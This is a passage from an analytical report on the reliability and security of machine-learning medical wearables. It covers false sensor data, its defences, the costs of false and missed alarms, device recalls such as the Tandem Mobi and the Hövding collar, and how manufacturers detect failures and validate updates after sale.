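If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of its inputs, robustness is worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points.

For a personal device, p would probably be far smaller. Suppose a million people use a glucose predictor with 95% accuracy, and attackers falsify one day of readings for 100 of them each year. One reading in 3.65 million would then be false. Even if an error on a false reading did 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, robustness would be worthwhile only if it lowered accuracy by less than about a quarter of a percentage point.

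These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The formula also treats the attack rate as fixed, though a well-known weakness might attract more attackers. Still, a defence that makes a device slightly worse for everyone seems worthwhile only if it prevents a lot of harm to the few people who are attacked.

### Why connected sensors worry researchers

Elnawawy and colleagues would answer that an easier attack may not be possible. In their scenario, the insulin pump and the server that runs the network are secure, but the attacker can still cause a wrong dose by changing what the sensor reports. A manufacturer can protect its own pump but has much less control over a sensor or phone that another company made.

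Users also put these systems together themselves. The commercial app the study used as its model works with nine types of continuous glucose sensor and with ordinary glucose meters, and each user may have a different phone, so the manufacturer can't test every combination in advance. Mitra and colleagues cite a survey that found 993 security weaknesses in medical products, 160 of which could be exploited with publicly available tools. Hospitals usually have staff to deal with such problems, but most people who wear a device at home don't.

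Plausible false data can also be harder to notice than a cruder attack. If somebody blocks a sensor's signal, the device can warn the wearer that the connection is lost. A false glucose reading within the normal human range doesn't trigger that warning, and the wearer may have no reason to doubt it. This is the strongest reason to treat false data as a separate problem from ordinary sabotage.

The two positions are largely compatible. Both imply that manufacturers should secure the sensor and its connection first. They differ on what to do if that fails. The evidence about small, carefully chosen changes is weak, because most of it comes from digital tests, and attacks succeeded far less often in the one physical test described above. The evidence about plausible false data is stronger, but that problem affects conventional software too.

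### Has it happened?

Nobody appears to have documented a case of someone harming a patient by feeding false data to a learned component in a medical device. Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 reports of malfunctions, injuries and other adverse events involving devices with machine learning between 2015 and 2024, and describe none of them as an attack. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, 2026) calls real attacks on the data of connected medical devices "uncommon" and cites no example.

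The record looks similar for software that detects intruders on computer networks, a field where attackers are plentiful. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier research that found no concrete evidence of real intruders using the mathematical methods common in academic studies. Simpler changes that require no knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

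A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened for medical devices than for computer networks, because perhaps nobody is looking for them. A falsified reading can look just like one from a faulty sensor. Mitra and colleagues cite a study in which more than 80% of adverse event reports for devices with machine learning involved missing or wrong input data. Accidents probably explain nearly all of these, but an investigator who expected a faulty sensor might not check for tampering.

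### Authenticated connections

The most direct defence is to authenticate the data. The sensor attaches a cryptographic code to each message, and the receiver uses it to check that the message came from that sensor and that nobody changed it on the way. If the code also covers the time or a message number, the receiver can reject old messages that somebody sends again. Unlike robust training, authentication doesn't alter the network, so it shouldn't reduce the network's accuracy.

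Han and colleagues recommended in 2019 that systems certify data from the moment a device records it, and Ugwuabonyi and Perkins suggest authentication as a remedy for attacks that their detectors missed. None of these studies measured how many attacks authentication would stop or how much battery power and delay it would add. Authentication also can't correct a signal that was already false when the sensor recorded it. In the physical ECG test, the interference entered before the equipment digitized the signal, so an authentication code added afterwards would have certified a false recording.

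### Requiring two sensors to agree

A device can also compare readings from two sensors, since an attacker may control only one. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested this on 627 hospital recordings that contained both an ECG and a pulse signal from a light sensor. They altered the recordings digitally and ran them through an alarm program they had written, rather than a marketed monitor. The program raised an alarm for a missing, very slow or very fast heartbeat. The simulated attackers could change one signal, both signals separately, or both in a consistent way.

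The table compares a version that used only the ECG with one that required both signals to agree.

| | ECG alone | Both must agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real alarms for a missing heartbeat that the program also raised | 88% | 65% |
| The same for a very slow heartbeat | 85% | 56% |
| The same for a very fast heartbeat | 82% | 20% |
| Normal ten-second windows that set off an alarm | 15% | 3.7% |
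| False alarms created by an implausible ECG | 41% | 2.2% |
| Real alarms suppressed by substituting an old pulse signal | 0% | 38% |
| Real alarms suppressed by substituting old recordings of both signals | 32% | 48% |

Requiring the ECG and pulse signal to agree almost eliminated false alarms caused by an attacker who controlled only the ECG, but it also let an attacker who controlled only the pulse signal block real alarms. The Pixel Watch's gates involve the same trade-off. Even without an attacker, the requirement made the program miss many more emergencies, partly because the pulse signal is unreliable when the heart beats very fast.

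The suppression figures for the version that required agreement come from only 47 windows, so they are imprecise. The ten-second windows also don't show whether a continuous monitor would have raised the alarm a little later. Designers can still use the general result, which is that requiring sensors to agree makes sense if false alarms are the main worry but can be dangerous if missed emergencies matter more.

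### Making the network more robust

Developers can train a network on altered recordings with their correct labels. Han and colleagues point out that this protects only against the types of alteration used in training. According to Raff and colleagues, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and it usually lowers accuracy.

An alternative, randomised smoothing, runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, which allows a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, consider the delay from the extra runs impractical for real-time patient monitoring. They propose training an ECG network to rely on features with a known physiological meaning, and report that it matches the guaranteed robustness of smoothing while running only once per input. Like solvers' robustness proofs, these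 guarantees cover only small changes, so they would rarely apply to a glucose reading that somebody has entirely replaced. The dose cap in GlucOS wouldn't correct such a reading either, because it relies on the same sensor.

### Detecting false data

Anomaly detectors, which check for unfamiliar inputs, can also be used to detect false data. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found that such detectors have trouble with differences between patients. If a patient's glucose is often high, a false high reading doesn't stand out. A detector trained on all patients' data may therefore learn to accept a very wide range of readings.

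ROAST trains the detector only on the patients whose data an attack changes least, together with some altered examples. For glucose, this meant three of the 12 patients. The researchers also tested it on hospital data for predicting death and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their attacker can change data on its way from the sensor to the app but doesn't know that a detector exists. The attacker had full knowledge of the prediction network in some tests but not others. All the tests were digital and used stand-in networks, not a marketed device.

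Compared with training on all patients, ROAST raised the detectors' sensitivity to false data by a relative 16.2% on average when the attacker didn't know the prediction network, and by a relative 3.93% when the attacker did. Across a wider set of tests, sensitivity for the patients who were easier to attack rose from 65% to 71%, so the detectors still missed 29% of the false data for those patients.

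The paper says that ROAST largely preserves precision, or positive predictive value. It did for most detectors, but in the tests where the attacker had full knowledge of the network, one type's precision fell from 60% to 39%. Another's stayed at about 54%, so nearly half of its warnings were triggered by genuine data. In ordinary use, where attacks are extremely rare, almost all of its warnings would be false. An attacker who knew about the detector might also find changes that it would miss, a problem the researchers leave for future work.

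Ugwuabonyi and Perkins found similar limits. When an attacker replaced both signals with old recordings, six learned detectors could hardly distinguish them from unaltered data, because the recordings were genuine and contained nothing unusual. The detectors also wrongly flagged 1.5% to 3.9% of unaltered ten-second windows. At those rates, someone who wore a device for 24 hours would get roughly 130 to 340 false warnings of tampering.

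The researchers also trained a classifier to tell attacks, sensor faults and real emergencies apart. It recognised attacks very well, but of 92 windows from real emergencies it identified only two correctly and labelled 71 as attacks. More training data from emergencies helped only a little. A monitor that used this classifier to discard falsified signals would have thrown away most of the data from patients who needed help.

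## What false and missed alarms cost, and how far to rely on the device

How much accuracy a manufacturer should give up to prevent false alarms depends on the harm those alarms do, and much of that harm falls on people who don't wear the device. In the Pixel Watch trials, the watch placed one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million watches worn day and night would place about 46,000 such calls a year. At the lower rate that Google later reported from customers, one per 75 person-years, they would still place about 13,000.

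### How many of the calls would be real

The answer depends on how often wearers have a cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association estimates that 356,000 people a year have one outside a hospital in the United States, or about one in every 1,000 people. Shah and Sunshine imply a rate of roughly one per 10,000 person-years, a tenth of that. The two figures may describe different people, since the national count includes people with known heart disease, whom Google excludes from its intended users. But the lower figure is only a loose description, so the table uses both. The table assumes a million wearers and the published sensitivity of 67.23%.

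| Arrests a year | Arrests detected | Share of calls that are real, at the trial rate | Share of calls that are real, at the customer rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 672 | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 67 | 0.15% | 0.5% |

This calculation is only illustrative because its inputs are weak. The incidence is the weakest, since the choice of value changes the answer tenfold. The sensitivity comes from tests on people wearing an inflatable arm cuff, and the trial's false-call rate is based on a single call. The calculation also assumes that users never take the watch off to charge it.

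Still, even the most favourable of the four results means about 20 false calls for each real one. A more sensitive detector would help little, since catching every arrest would raise the 1.4% only to 2.1%. With 1,000 arrests a year, half of the calls would be real only if false calls fell to one per 1,500 user-years, a twentieth of the rate among Google's customers.

The effect of false calls on an ambulance service depends on how it responds. If every false call occupied one ambulance for an hour (an invented figure), the trial rate would keep five ambulances busy around the clock for each million wearers, and the customer rate would keep one or two busy. In many countries, a call handler first decides whether to send anyone. Shah and Sunshine say that the watch's message includes the suspected type of emergency, the wearer's location and the fact that a wearable detected it. The handler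 can then stop the response if the wearer answers and is well. But a heavy sleeper who hasn't noticed the countdown may not answer, and the handler can't tell over the phone whether he is asleep or his heart has stopped.

Jake Sunshine's report that emergency services haven't complained is somewhat reassuring. Dispatch centres' counts of automatic calls, with records of what crews found, would be much better evidence, particularly because false calls may not be spread evenly. If skiing set off a crash detector, for example, the dispatch centre nearest the slopes would take most of the calls.

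Because falls are common, a larger share of a fall detector's calls can follow real events. The hypothetical fall watch in the safety-case example was allowed one false call per user-year, or a million a year across a million wearers. At one fall per person every 1,000 days, the estimate behind the real-fall recordings, those wearers would have 365,000 falls a year. If the watch called after nine in ten of them, about a quarter of its calls would follow a real fall. That is a much higher share than for the pulse feature, despite a false-call rate more than 20 times as high. Many of the people who fell wouldn't need an ambulance, so the share of useful calls would be lower. Serious car crashes are rarer than falls, so the same false-call rate would be hard to defend in a crash detector.

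### When a false alarm stops the treatment

A false alarm can waste other people's time, and it can also injure the wearer if the device responds by withdrawing treatment.

An insulin pump delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, and the tube can become blocked. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that raised blockage alarms when nothing was blocked. According to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's notice, a pump that wrongly detects a blockage suspends insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October the company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Tandem asked customers to stop using the identified pumps and sent new instructions to everyone else with a Mobi.

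Neither this account nor the pump's clearance summary mentions a learned component, and nothing else published so far shows that the blockage detector was learned. The recall is still evidence of what false alarms can do, whether or not the detector was learned.

Suspending insulin is a reasonable response to a real blockage, because insulin that has built up behind the blockage may enter the body all at once when the tube clears. Tandem tested for this before the pump went on sale. But if the alarm is false, suspending insulin stops delivery through a working tube. Pumps use fast-acting insulin, so little remains in the body once delivery stops. The Mobi has no screen and alerts the user with lights, sounds and vibration. A user who sleeps through these alerts gets no insulin until they wake.

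The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the Mobi reports how quickly 32 test pumps detected real blockages.

| Delivery | Typical time to detection | Longest time | Insulin undelivered by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A single dose of at least 2.5 units | 46 seconds | 3 minutes | |
| 2 units an hour | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 1.3 units, at most 4 |
| 0.1 units an hour | 17 hours 11 minutes | 36 hours | 1.7 units, at most 3.6 |

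The last column is calculated from the others. The times differ greatly, but the amounts of missing insulin are similar, which suggests that the pump detects a blockage only after a certain amount has backed up. An engineer could make it react sooner by lowering that amount, but this would probably cause more false alarms. The summary gives no false-alarm rate, so a reader can't judge that tradeoff. For a seizure alarm, the FDA asked for figures on both detection and false alarms.

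These injuries show that false blockage alarms are more than a nuisance. A developer who counted every false alarm as a minor error and every missed blockage as a serious one would have set the threshold in the wrong place. Estimating a user's risk of injury would also require knowing how many people wear the pump and for how long.

Other pumps have stopped for similar reasons. An earlier FDA notice about the Mobi concerned software that could wrongly detect a motor failure, apparently in the small motor that makes the pump vibrate during an alert. MedTech Dive reports that this fault also stopped insulin delivery, with four serious injuries reported by early November. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025), a news item from the American College of Physicians, describes a speaker problem in another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2, that could trigger an error and stop insulin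 delivery. The problem led to 700 reports of adverse events and 59 reports of injuries. In both cases, a real or wrongly detected fault in the part that alerts the user interrupted treatment.

The designer of such a pump has no completely safe option. If the pump keeps running with a broken alarm, the user may miss a real emergency, and if it stops, the user may run out of insulin. The designers of GlucOS faced the same problem. For the motor fault, the FDA advised users to have another way of taking insulin ready and to check their blood sugar regularly.

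### Why 20% against 4% isn't the watch's effect

Whether 13,000 false calls are worth accepting depends on how much the real ones improve survival. Shah and Sunshine base the potential benefit on the gap between 20% survival in witnessed arrests and 4% in unwitnessed ones, and describe the watch as a way to turn unwitnessed arrests into "functionally witnessed ones". The actual benefit depends on how closely an arrest detected by the watch resembles one witnessed by a person.

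The watch cannot start chest compressions, and it calls for help later than a witness would. Suppose it takes a minute to detect the arrest and 35 seconds to check for a response, and the ambulance takes another seven minutes. The wearer has then gone more than eight and a half minutes without resuscitation. If each minute removes 7–10% of the remaining chance of survival, the wearer's chance is now 40–54% of what it would have been with immediate help. A locked door may delay the crew further.

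The two groups of patients also differ in ways unrelated to whether anyone saw the arrest. Someone who collapses at a football match may be younger and fitter than someone who dies in bed, and may be closer to a defibrillator. Some unwitnessed arrests probably follow a slow decline that the watch wouldn't detect. The survival gap already existed between people who weren't wearing a watch, so a watch can't have caused it. The size of the gap also varies. Shah and Sunshine report that survival is 7.7 times higher in witnessed arrests across the wider evidence, but it is five times higher in the Seattle figures.

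The watch could still make a large difference for people who have an unwitnessed cardiac arrest, even if it falls well short of a human witness. About half of them get no resuscitation at all because they are found too late, and almost any call for help would improve on that. To measure this effect, researchers would have to look at what happens after the call.

### An alert needs somebody who can respond

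Two randomised trials reported in 2026 tested a different way of getting help to people sooner, in which a phone app alerted nearby volunteers after dispatchers received an emergency call.

In the HeartRunner trial in the Capital Region of Denmark, researchers randomly assigned 2,060 suspected cardiac arrests to the usual response alone or with volunteers added. The European Society of Cardiology's summary, ESC (2026), gives results separately for volunteers who could probably arrive within three minutes and for those who needed three to nine.

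| | Volunteers alerted | Usual response only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30-day survival, volunteers under three minutes away | 15% | 17% |
| 30-day survival, volunteers three to nine minutes away | 13% | 14% |
| CPR from a bystander, three to nine minutes away | 86% | 75% |
| Defibrillation by a bystander, three to nine minutes away | 14% | 6% |

With the volunteers' help, more patients got chest compressions, and more than twice as many got a shock before the ambulance came, but survival didn't improve. Fredrik Folke, who led the trial, thinks this is because ambulances arrived after only about seven minutes, which left the volunteers little time to make a difference.

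The trial can't rule out a small benefit. With about 1,000 patients in each arm and survival around 15%, the difference in survival is uncertain by roughly three percentage points either way, so alerts could still have raised survival by a point or two. But the trial is strong evidence against a gain of anything like 16 points in a place with fast ambulances.

The second trial tested PulsePoint Respond, an app that alerts volunteers to suspected arrests in public places. ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026) reports that researchers in British Columbia and Columbus, Ohio, randomised 17,547 emergency calls between June 2021 and March 2026. The main analysis included 355 confirmed arrests, 178 of which were assigned to volunteer alerts. The alerts didn't significantly increase bystanders' use of CPR or defibrillators. The process failed at an earlier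 step than in Denmark, since the extra notifications didn't clearly produce extra help. Bystanders in these communities already stepped in fairly often, which left less room for improvement, and 355 patients are too few to exclude a modest effect.

An observational study in Victoria, Australia, had a much more favourable result. In *Smartphone‐activated volunteer responders and survival to discharge after out‐of‐hospital cardiac arrests*, Delardes, Gregers and colleagues (2025) found that patients were 37% more likely to survive when a volunteer reached them before the ambulance. The researchers adjusted for differences in risk, but they compared patients by who arrived first, which wasn't random. A volunteer may arrive first because the patient collapsed in a busy street, for example. The randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing all patients for whom an alert was sent with all those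 for whom it wasn't, whether or not a volunteer came. Both findings could be true, since a volunteer who arrives early may help a lot even if the average alert helps little.

None of these studies tested a watch. In the Danish table, three quarters of the comparison patients already had CPR from a bystander. Someone who is alone when their heart stops gets none, and without a watch may have no emergency call either, so a watch could add more than the volunteers did. But it could also add less, because volunteers can reach a patient in a shopping centre more easily than one behind a front door.

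A dispatch centre could also pass the watch's calls on to volunteers, but at the rates in the first table, at least 19 in 20 of those alerts would send a volunteer to someone who was fine. Volunteers might put up with this a few times and then stop responding. False calls would then also reduce the watch's benefit, because those volunteers wouldn't help in a real arrest.

This rough calculation assumes that the million wearers have 1,000 arrests a year. Shah and Sunshine estimate that half to three quarters of arrests are unwitnessed, so the watch would detect 336 to 504 of those. If each call raised survival from 4% to 20%, it would save 54 to 81 lives a year. If it raised survival only to 8% (an invented figure), it would save 13 to 20. At the customer rate of false calls, there would be about 165 to 1,000 false calls for each life saved. A health service might well accept 165, but before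 encouraging millions of people to switch the feature on, it would want to know which end of the range was right and whether its wearers had anything like 1,000 arrests per million a year.

### Ignored alarms

Many alarms go to a person who can choose not to respond. A parent who receives alerts from a seizure wristband may get out of bed for the first ten false ones and not for the eleventh. The protection that the child gets is then

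detector's sensitivity × chance that the parent responds

Suppose one setting detects 80% of seizures and the parent responds to 95% of alerts, so the child gets help in 76% of seizures. A more sensitive setting detects 90%, but it raises so many false alarms that the parent responds to only 80% of alerts, and the child gets help in 72% of seizures. These numbers are invented, and a trial that reports only sensitivity and false alarms can't provide the real ones. Most of EpiMonitor's alarms in home recordings were false, and it would be worth measuring how caregivers behave after a few months of frequent false alarms.

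For cardiac arrest detection, the evidence so far is mostly about what people expect. Van den Beuken, van Schuppen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Users’ Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection*, surveyed 1,005 smartwatch owners and 1,344 patients at increased risk of cardiac arrest in the Netherlands. About three quarters of each group said they would use a smartwatch that detects cardiac arrest automatically. In open-ended answers, 114 people raised concerns about its accuracy and reliability. They thought false alarms could strain the health system, cause anxiety and reduce trust in the technology.

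The most common reason for refusing or hesitating was not wanting to be resuscitated, which accuracy figures don't capture. For these people, even a correct call may be harmful. An automatic message to the crew that describes a lost pulse and a location doesn't include this wish, so anyone who has it should consider it before turning the feature on.

### Relying on it too much

In the same survey, 98 people wrote that the watch could reduce stress, and some expected to feel secure enough to be more physically active. That could be a benefit, since fear keeps some heart patients from exercising. It could also lead to over-reliance, for example if someone goes running alone who would otherwise have gone with a friend. Another 23 people expected the watch to make them more anxious by constantly reminding them of cardiac arrest.

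The respondents hadn't used the product, and the researchers who described it to them were developing it. Their attitudes toward it can't show whether people who own a watch take more risks. A study of actual behaviour would need to follow people before and after they got the feature, ideally with a comparison group, and record how often they did things like exercise alone or skip medical appointments.

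Even so, we can calculate how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Without a watch, 96 of every 100 people with an unwitnessed arrest die. If the watch called for help in two thirds of cases, and each call was as useful as a human witness, about 85 would die. So if wearers' behaviour led to 13% more unwitnessed arrests, as many would die as without the watch. If those calls raised survival only to 8%, an increase of about 3% would be enough. This calculation leaves out any long-term reduction in risk from exercise. The margin is small because most people would still die even with the watch, and someone who thinks the watch makes an arrest survivable has no reason to suspect this.

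The patients in the survey were about as keen on the technology as the ordinary watch owners. More than half of the patients had cardiovascular disease, and 78 had already had a cardiac arrest. Many of them would therefore be outside the group Google intends its pulse feature for. The survey asked about a Dutch system still in development, but similar patients might buy Google's watch and rely on it.

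### How far to rely on it

A sensible user first considers what protection they would have without the device. A healthy person who lives alone may have none, while a heart patient may have a prescribed monitor.

The harder cases involve informal protection, such as having other people around. In an invented example, somebody else would be present for 40% of a person's possible cardiac arrests. The table uses the Seattle survival figures and assumes the watch detects 67% of arrests and adds no benefit when a witness is present.

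| | Survival if a call raises it from 4% to 8% | Survival if a call raises it from 4% to 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company, no watch | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Company and watch | 12.0% | 16.9% |
| Watch, no company | 6.7% | 14.8% |

If the watch's call is as good as a witness, this person could give up having company and still be better off than before. If the call is worth much less, giving up company would remove more protection than the watch adds. Nobody has measured which column is closer to the truth, but keeping company gives the best result in both. The same reasoning applies to keeping spare insulin or a daughter's evening phone call. These precautions are usually a small burden compared with the uncertainty about the device.

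It is worth responding to an alarm even when it is probably false. If only 1.4% of calls are real, responding is still worthwhile when failing to help in a real emergency would be more than about 70 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. The decision is easy for a relative who can ring back or knock on the door, because responding takes so little effort.

A silent watch is easier to misread than an alarm. Suppose a man doesn't answer his phone, and his daughter, before considering his watch, thinks there is a 2% chance that his heart has stopped. The watch hasn't called anyone. If it detects 67% of cardiac arrests, the lack of a call lowers the chance to about 0.7%. If he was moving when his heart stopped, the watch may detect as few as 31%, and the chance falls only to 1.4%. If the watch is on its charger or has no mobile signal, it couldn't have called, so the chance is still 2%.

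Ordinary hardware faults can have the same effect. ACP also describes a recall of Dexcom glucose receivers whose speakers might not sound when blood sugar was dangerously low or high. A user who felt shaky and waited for the alarm could have waited too long, even though the sensor was reading correctly. Someone with symptoms should check their glucose with another meter or call for help, whether or not the alarm sounds.

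## Whether failures are found and corrected after sale

When a watch misses a cardiac arrest, its manufacturer usually doesn't find out. False alarms are much easier to detect, because wearers dismiss them on the screen and the company can count the dismissals.

A million watches would place about 37 false calls a day at the rate Google reports from its customers, which is one per 75 person-years. If a bad update doubled the rate, the company would see around 73 calls on the first day, far more than chance could explain. It would notice even a 10% rise within about a month.

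Suppose the same update lowered sensitivity from 67% to 50%. If these wearers have 100 arrests a year, real calls would fall from 67 to 50. A count of 67 commonly varies by about eight from year to year, so even after a full year the company could suspect a decline but not be sure of it. With 1,000 arrests a year, it could be fairly sure after three months. In either case, it would need to know which of its roughly 13,000 calls were real. A less sensitive detector also tends to raise fewer false alarms, so a company that tracked only false alarms would think the update had helped.

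### How to find a missed arrest

With users' consent, researchers can match a manufacturer's customer list against ambulance and death records. They keep only the cardiac arrests that happened while the watch was charged and on the wrist, and count how many led to an automatic call. The result is the watch's sensitivity for natural arrests, which a tourniquet study can't measure.

Ambulance records alone would overstate the watch's sensitivity, because the watch's own calls create some of them. In an invented example, 100 wearers have a cardiac arrest while alone. The watch detects 67, and the ambulance service records all of these. Somebody finds 15 of the other 33 soon enough to call an ambulance, and the remaining 18 appear only in the death register. A study based on ambulance records would put the sensitivity at 67 out of 82, or 82%, when it is actually 67%. Death records fill part of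 the gap, but when someone dies alone, the certificate may give only the day a relative found the body, and it may list heart disease with no information about how suddenly the pulse stopped.

Stored sensor data can help with both problems, since a recording may contain the moment the pulse disappeared and some sign of whether the person was wearing the watch. But storing everything is a burden for a small device. An accelerometer that takes 32 readings a second along three axes, at two bytes each, produces about 17 megabytes a day. A manufacturer might save only the minutes around each alarm, but that leaves out every missed event. Saving recordings that scored just below the threshold would reveal near misses, but not an arrest that the network scored close to zero or that an earlier gate rejected. The data also come from the sensor whose performance is in doubt, so there is nothing to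 examine when it fails completely, as one wristband did in the DETECT-1c study.

Adverse-event reports depend on somebody noticing the failure, connecting it with the device and reporting it. The family of a man found dead in bed may not know that his watch had a pulse detector. The reports also don't include the number of people using the device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them, and they may not distinguish a bad sensor from a bad prediction. Some laws require companies to report failures, but a company can report only those it knows about. According to *If you have sold a dangerous product or service*, guidance from the Swedish Consumer Agency (Konsumentverket), a seller with reason to think a product is dangerous must inform the authority, act to protect customers and report related accidents.

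### How Hövding built its trigger

Failures should have been easier to find in the Hövding 3, a Swedish airbag collar for cyclists, because a rider who hits the road knows if the collar didn't inflate.

The company developed the trigger largely from staged crashes. In FashNerd's *Conversation With the Team Behind Third Generation Revolutionary Innovation The Hövding Helmet* (2020), the team describes more than 3,200 accidents staged with stunt riders and over 2,000 hours of normal cycling. Two thousand hours is a small sample for measuring false alarms. Even if the collar had never inflated by mistake in that time, the true rate could have been as high as one mistake per 667 hours, or about one every three years for someone who rides 200 hours a year. By the time of the interview, customers had logged over 160,000 trips, totaling 12 times the distance around the world. At 15 km/h, that is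 roughly 32,000 hours, or 16 times the developers' total for normal cycling.

It isn't clear whether the collar's trigger was a learned component. *Nordic-based inflatable airbag protects cyclists and sends accident alerts to emergency contacts* (2022), published by Nordic Semiconductor, which makes the collar's wireless chip, describes a proprietary algorithm based on AI. Prevas, an engineering firm that worked on the collar, writes that the algorithm is "taught" with data from real and arranged accidents. But the collar's maker called the algorithm "pre-programmed" when it approached US regulators in 2017, two years before the Hövding 3. A spokesman who described the staged crashes to the engineering magazine Eureka was less willing to discuss the software. Engineers could have used the crashes to train a model or to choose thresholds for hand-written rules, and either would be consistent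 with most of these descriptions. They certainly fitted the trigger to data in a broad sense, but nobody has published enough to establish that the engineers used machine learning to do it.

The company asked the United States to exempt its collar from the tests for ordinary bicycle helmets. In the *Briefing Package on the Petition for Inflatable Head Protective Devices* (2019), staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) recommended refusing. The company had sold more than 130,000 collars elsewhere and said that it kept improving the algorithm with data from units involved in incidents, but it gave the agency no incident data. The staff also criticised the Swedish test method that the company proposed to use instead. The method required the manufacturer to modify most of the samples, so a laboratory couldn't rely on collars bought from a shop. It also tested parts of the collar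 separately, which can miss a fault in the connection between them.

VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute, used the collars' stored data to compare trips that ended with an inflated airbag with trips before and after. The collar had shaken more on the trips that ended with inflation, and afterwards people seemed to ride more carefully, though not more slowly. This comparison is useful for studying cyclists, but it doesn't help to find crashes in which the airbag didn't inflate, because it starts from trips on which the airbag did.

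### The alleged defect and the sales ban

In 2023 the Swedish broadcaster SVT alleged that the company had concealed a hardware fault. A customer translated part of the report in a discussion on Galaxus' shop page *Hövding 3 Airbag*. According to this translation, the company's technicians had traced the problem to fretting corrosion, damage from electrical contacts rubbing together, which could interrupt power from the battery. Management had publicly blamed the software and said that a July 2022 update had solved the problem. SVT also alleged that customers who complained received replacements with the same type of fault.

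These are allegations, and the details rest on a shopper's translation, which is weak evidence. If they are true, the collar would have failed even with a perfect trigger algorithm. A software update cannot repair a worn contact, and a collar that has lost power probably records nothing about the crash.

*Swedish insurer criticizes Hövding*, an Outdoor Industry Compass article relaying a Swedish trade publication's report, describes another failure in crash tests by the German government agency BASt, where the airbag didn't inflate when a car struck at 40 km/h. The article doesn't establish whether the trigger, the power supply or something else was responsible.

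The Swedish Consumer Agency temporarily stopped sales of the collar on 1 November 2023. The Outdoor Industry Compass reports that the agency judged some units to have design flaws and the collar not to meet EU rules on personal protective equipment. The company disagreed and submitted test documents and expert opinions. On 15 December the agency made the ban permanent and ordered a recall. Shortly before Christmas, the company filed for bankruptcy and an administrative court intervened.

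News accounts disagree about what the court did. road.cc's *Airbag cycle helmet firm Hövding files for bankruptcy* and Bikerumor (2024) report that it overturned the ban and the recall, which sounds like a ruling that the agency was wrong. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *The Helmet Update* (2024) instead describes an injunction that lifted the sales ban until the court decided the case.

The company's own statement supports the second version. The Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *Airbag Bicycle Headgear* quotes the company as saying, "The administrative court has inhibited the Swedish Consumer Agency's decision". In Swedish law, *inhibition* means suspending a decision while a case continues, and the company also said the outcome of the court process was still unknown. The court therefore seems to have suspended the order without deciding whether the collar was safe. None of these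 accounts reports a final judgment. The institute campaigned against the US exemption, so it isn't a neutral source on the collar, but here it is quoting the company.

The Danish safety authority later agreed with the Swedish agency that the Hövding 3 didn't meet safety requirements. In February 2024 it announced in Sikkerhedsstyrelsen's *Alle nyheder* that it had asked shops to stop selling the product, and every seller it knew of agreed. The specific claim about corroded contacts and a cover-up, however, remains an allegation.

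Because of the bankruptcy, even a correct finding led to no repairs. According to the institute, owners got no recall, refund or warranty service, and nothing stops anyone who still has a Hövding 3 from wearing it. In August 2025 the Austrian company iSi Automotive announced that it had bought the patents and planned to sell a redesigned Hövding 4 by mid-2026. iSi accepts no responsibility for the earlier models.

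### How a repair can cause a new failure

Many faults are in software, and a manufacturer can often correct these without recalling the device. But retraining a network can introduce new failures, and these may go unnoticed if its overall score improves.

Suppose a fall detector catches 90 of 100 recorded falls and a retrained version catches 93. The new version may still miss six falls that the old one caught, if it also catches nine that the old one missed. That result would also be weak evidence of an overall improvement. If both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to six would occur about 61% of the time.

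A sensible retest would therefore include:

- new examples of the failure that prompted the change, which the developers haven't used for retraining
- every recorded event that the old version caught, with an explanation of any that the new version misses
- separate results for groups of users and types of event, since an average can hide a loss in one of them
- many hours of everyday wear, to measure false alarms
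- the compressed network on each model of the device, together with the rest of the software, including any limit or alarm that depends on its output

Developers can do much of the testing of an update with little effort by running the new detector on old recordings. They shouldn't judge one update after another on the same recordings, because each choice between versions fits the software a little more closely to those recordings.

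Old recordings are less useful for a device whose actions affect its later readings. If a new insulin controller would have given a larger dose at noon, the recorded glucose values for the afternoon no longer apply, and the developers need a simulator or another trial. The Pixel Watch has a mild form of this problem, because its extra lights come on only after the network detects a possible loss of pulse. If a new network detected one at a different moment, the old recording wouldn't contain the readings that the final gate uses.

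Companies can also release an update to a small share of customers first. If 10,000 people got a new version of the pulse detector, they would receive up to about 130 check-ins a week, based on Google's customer figures, which is enough for the company to notice a doubling within days. The same people would have only between one and ten cardiac arrests in a year, so a gradual release protects well against false alarms but offers almost no protection against missed events.

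### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new application to make a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in its original application and make them later without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, the guidance included a new section on version control. The current version is dated 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (National Law Review, 2025). It covers all the main routes to market, including 510(k) and De Novo, and explains when a change still requires a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

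The plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them and an assessment of their impact. The protocol has four components, shown in the table for an invented fall detector.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | Each specific change it intends to make | Retrain the network to catch more slow falls |
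| Protocol: data | How it will collect and separate data for training and testing | Real falls from people over 70, with nobody in both sets |
| Protocol: retraining | What may change, and what will prompt it | New fitted numbers and threshold, same network design |
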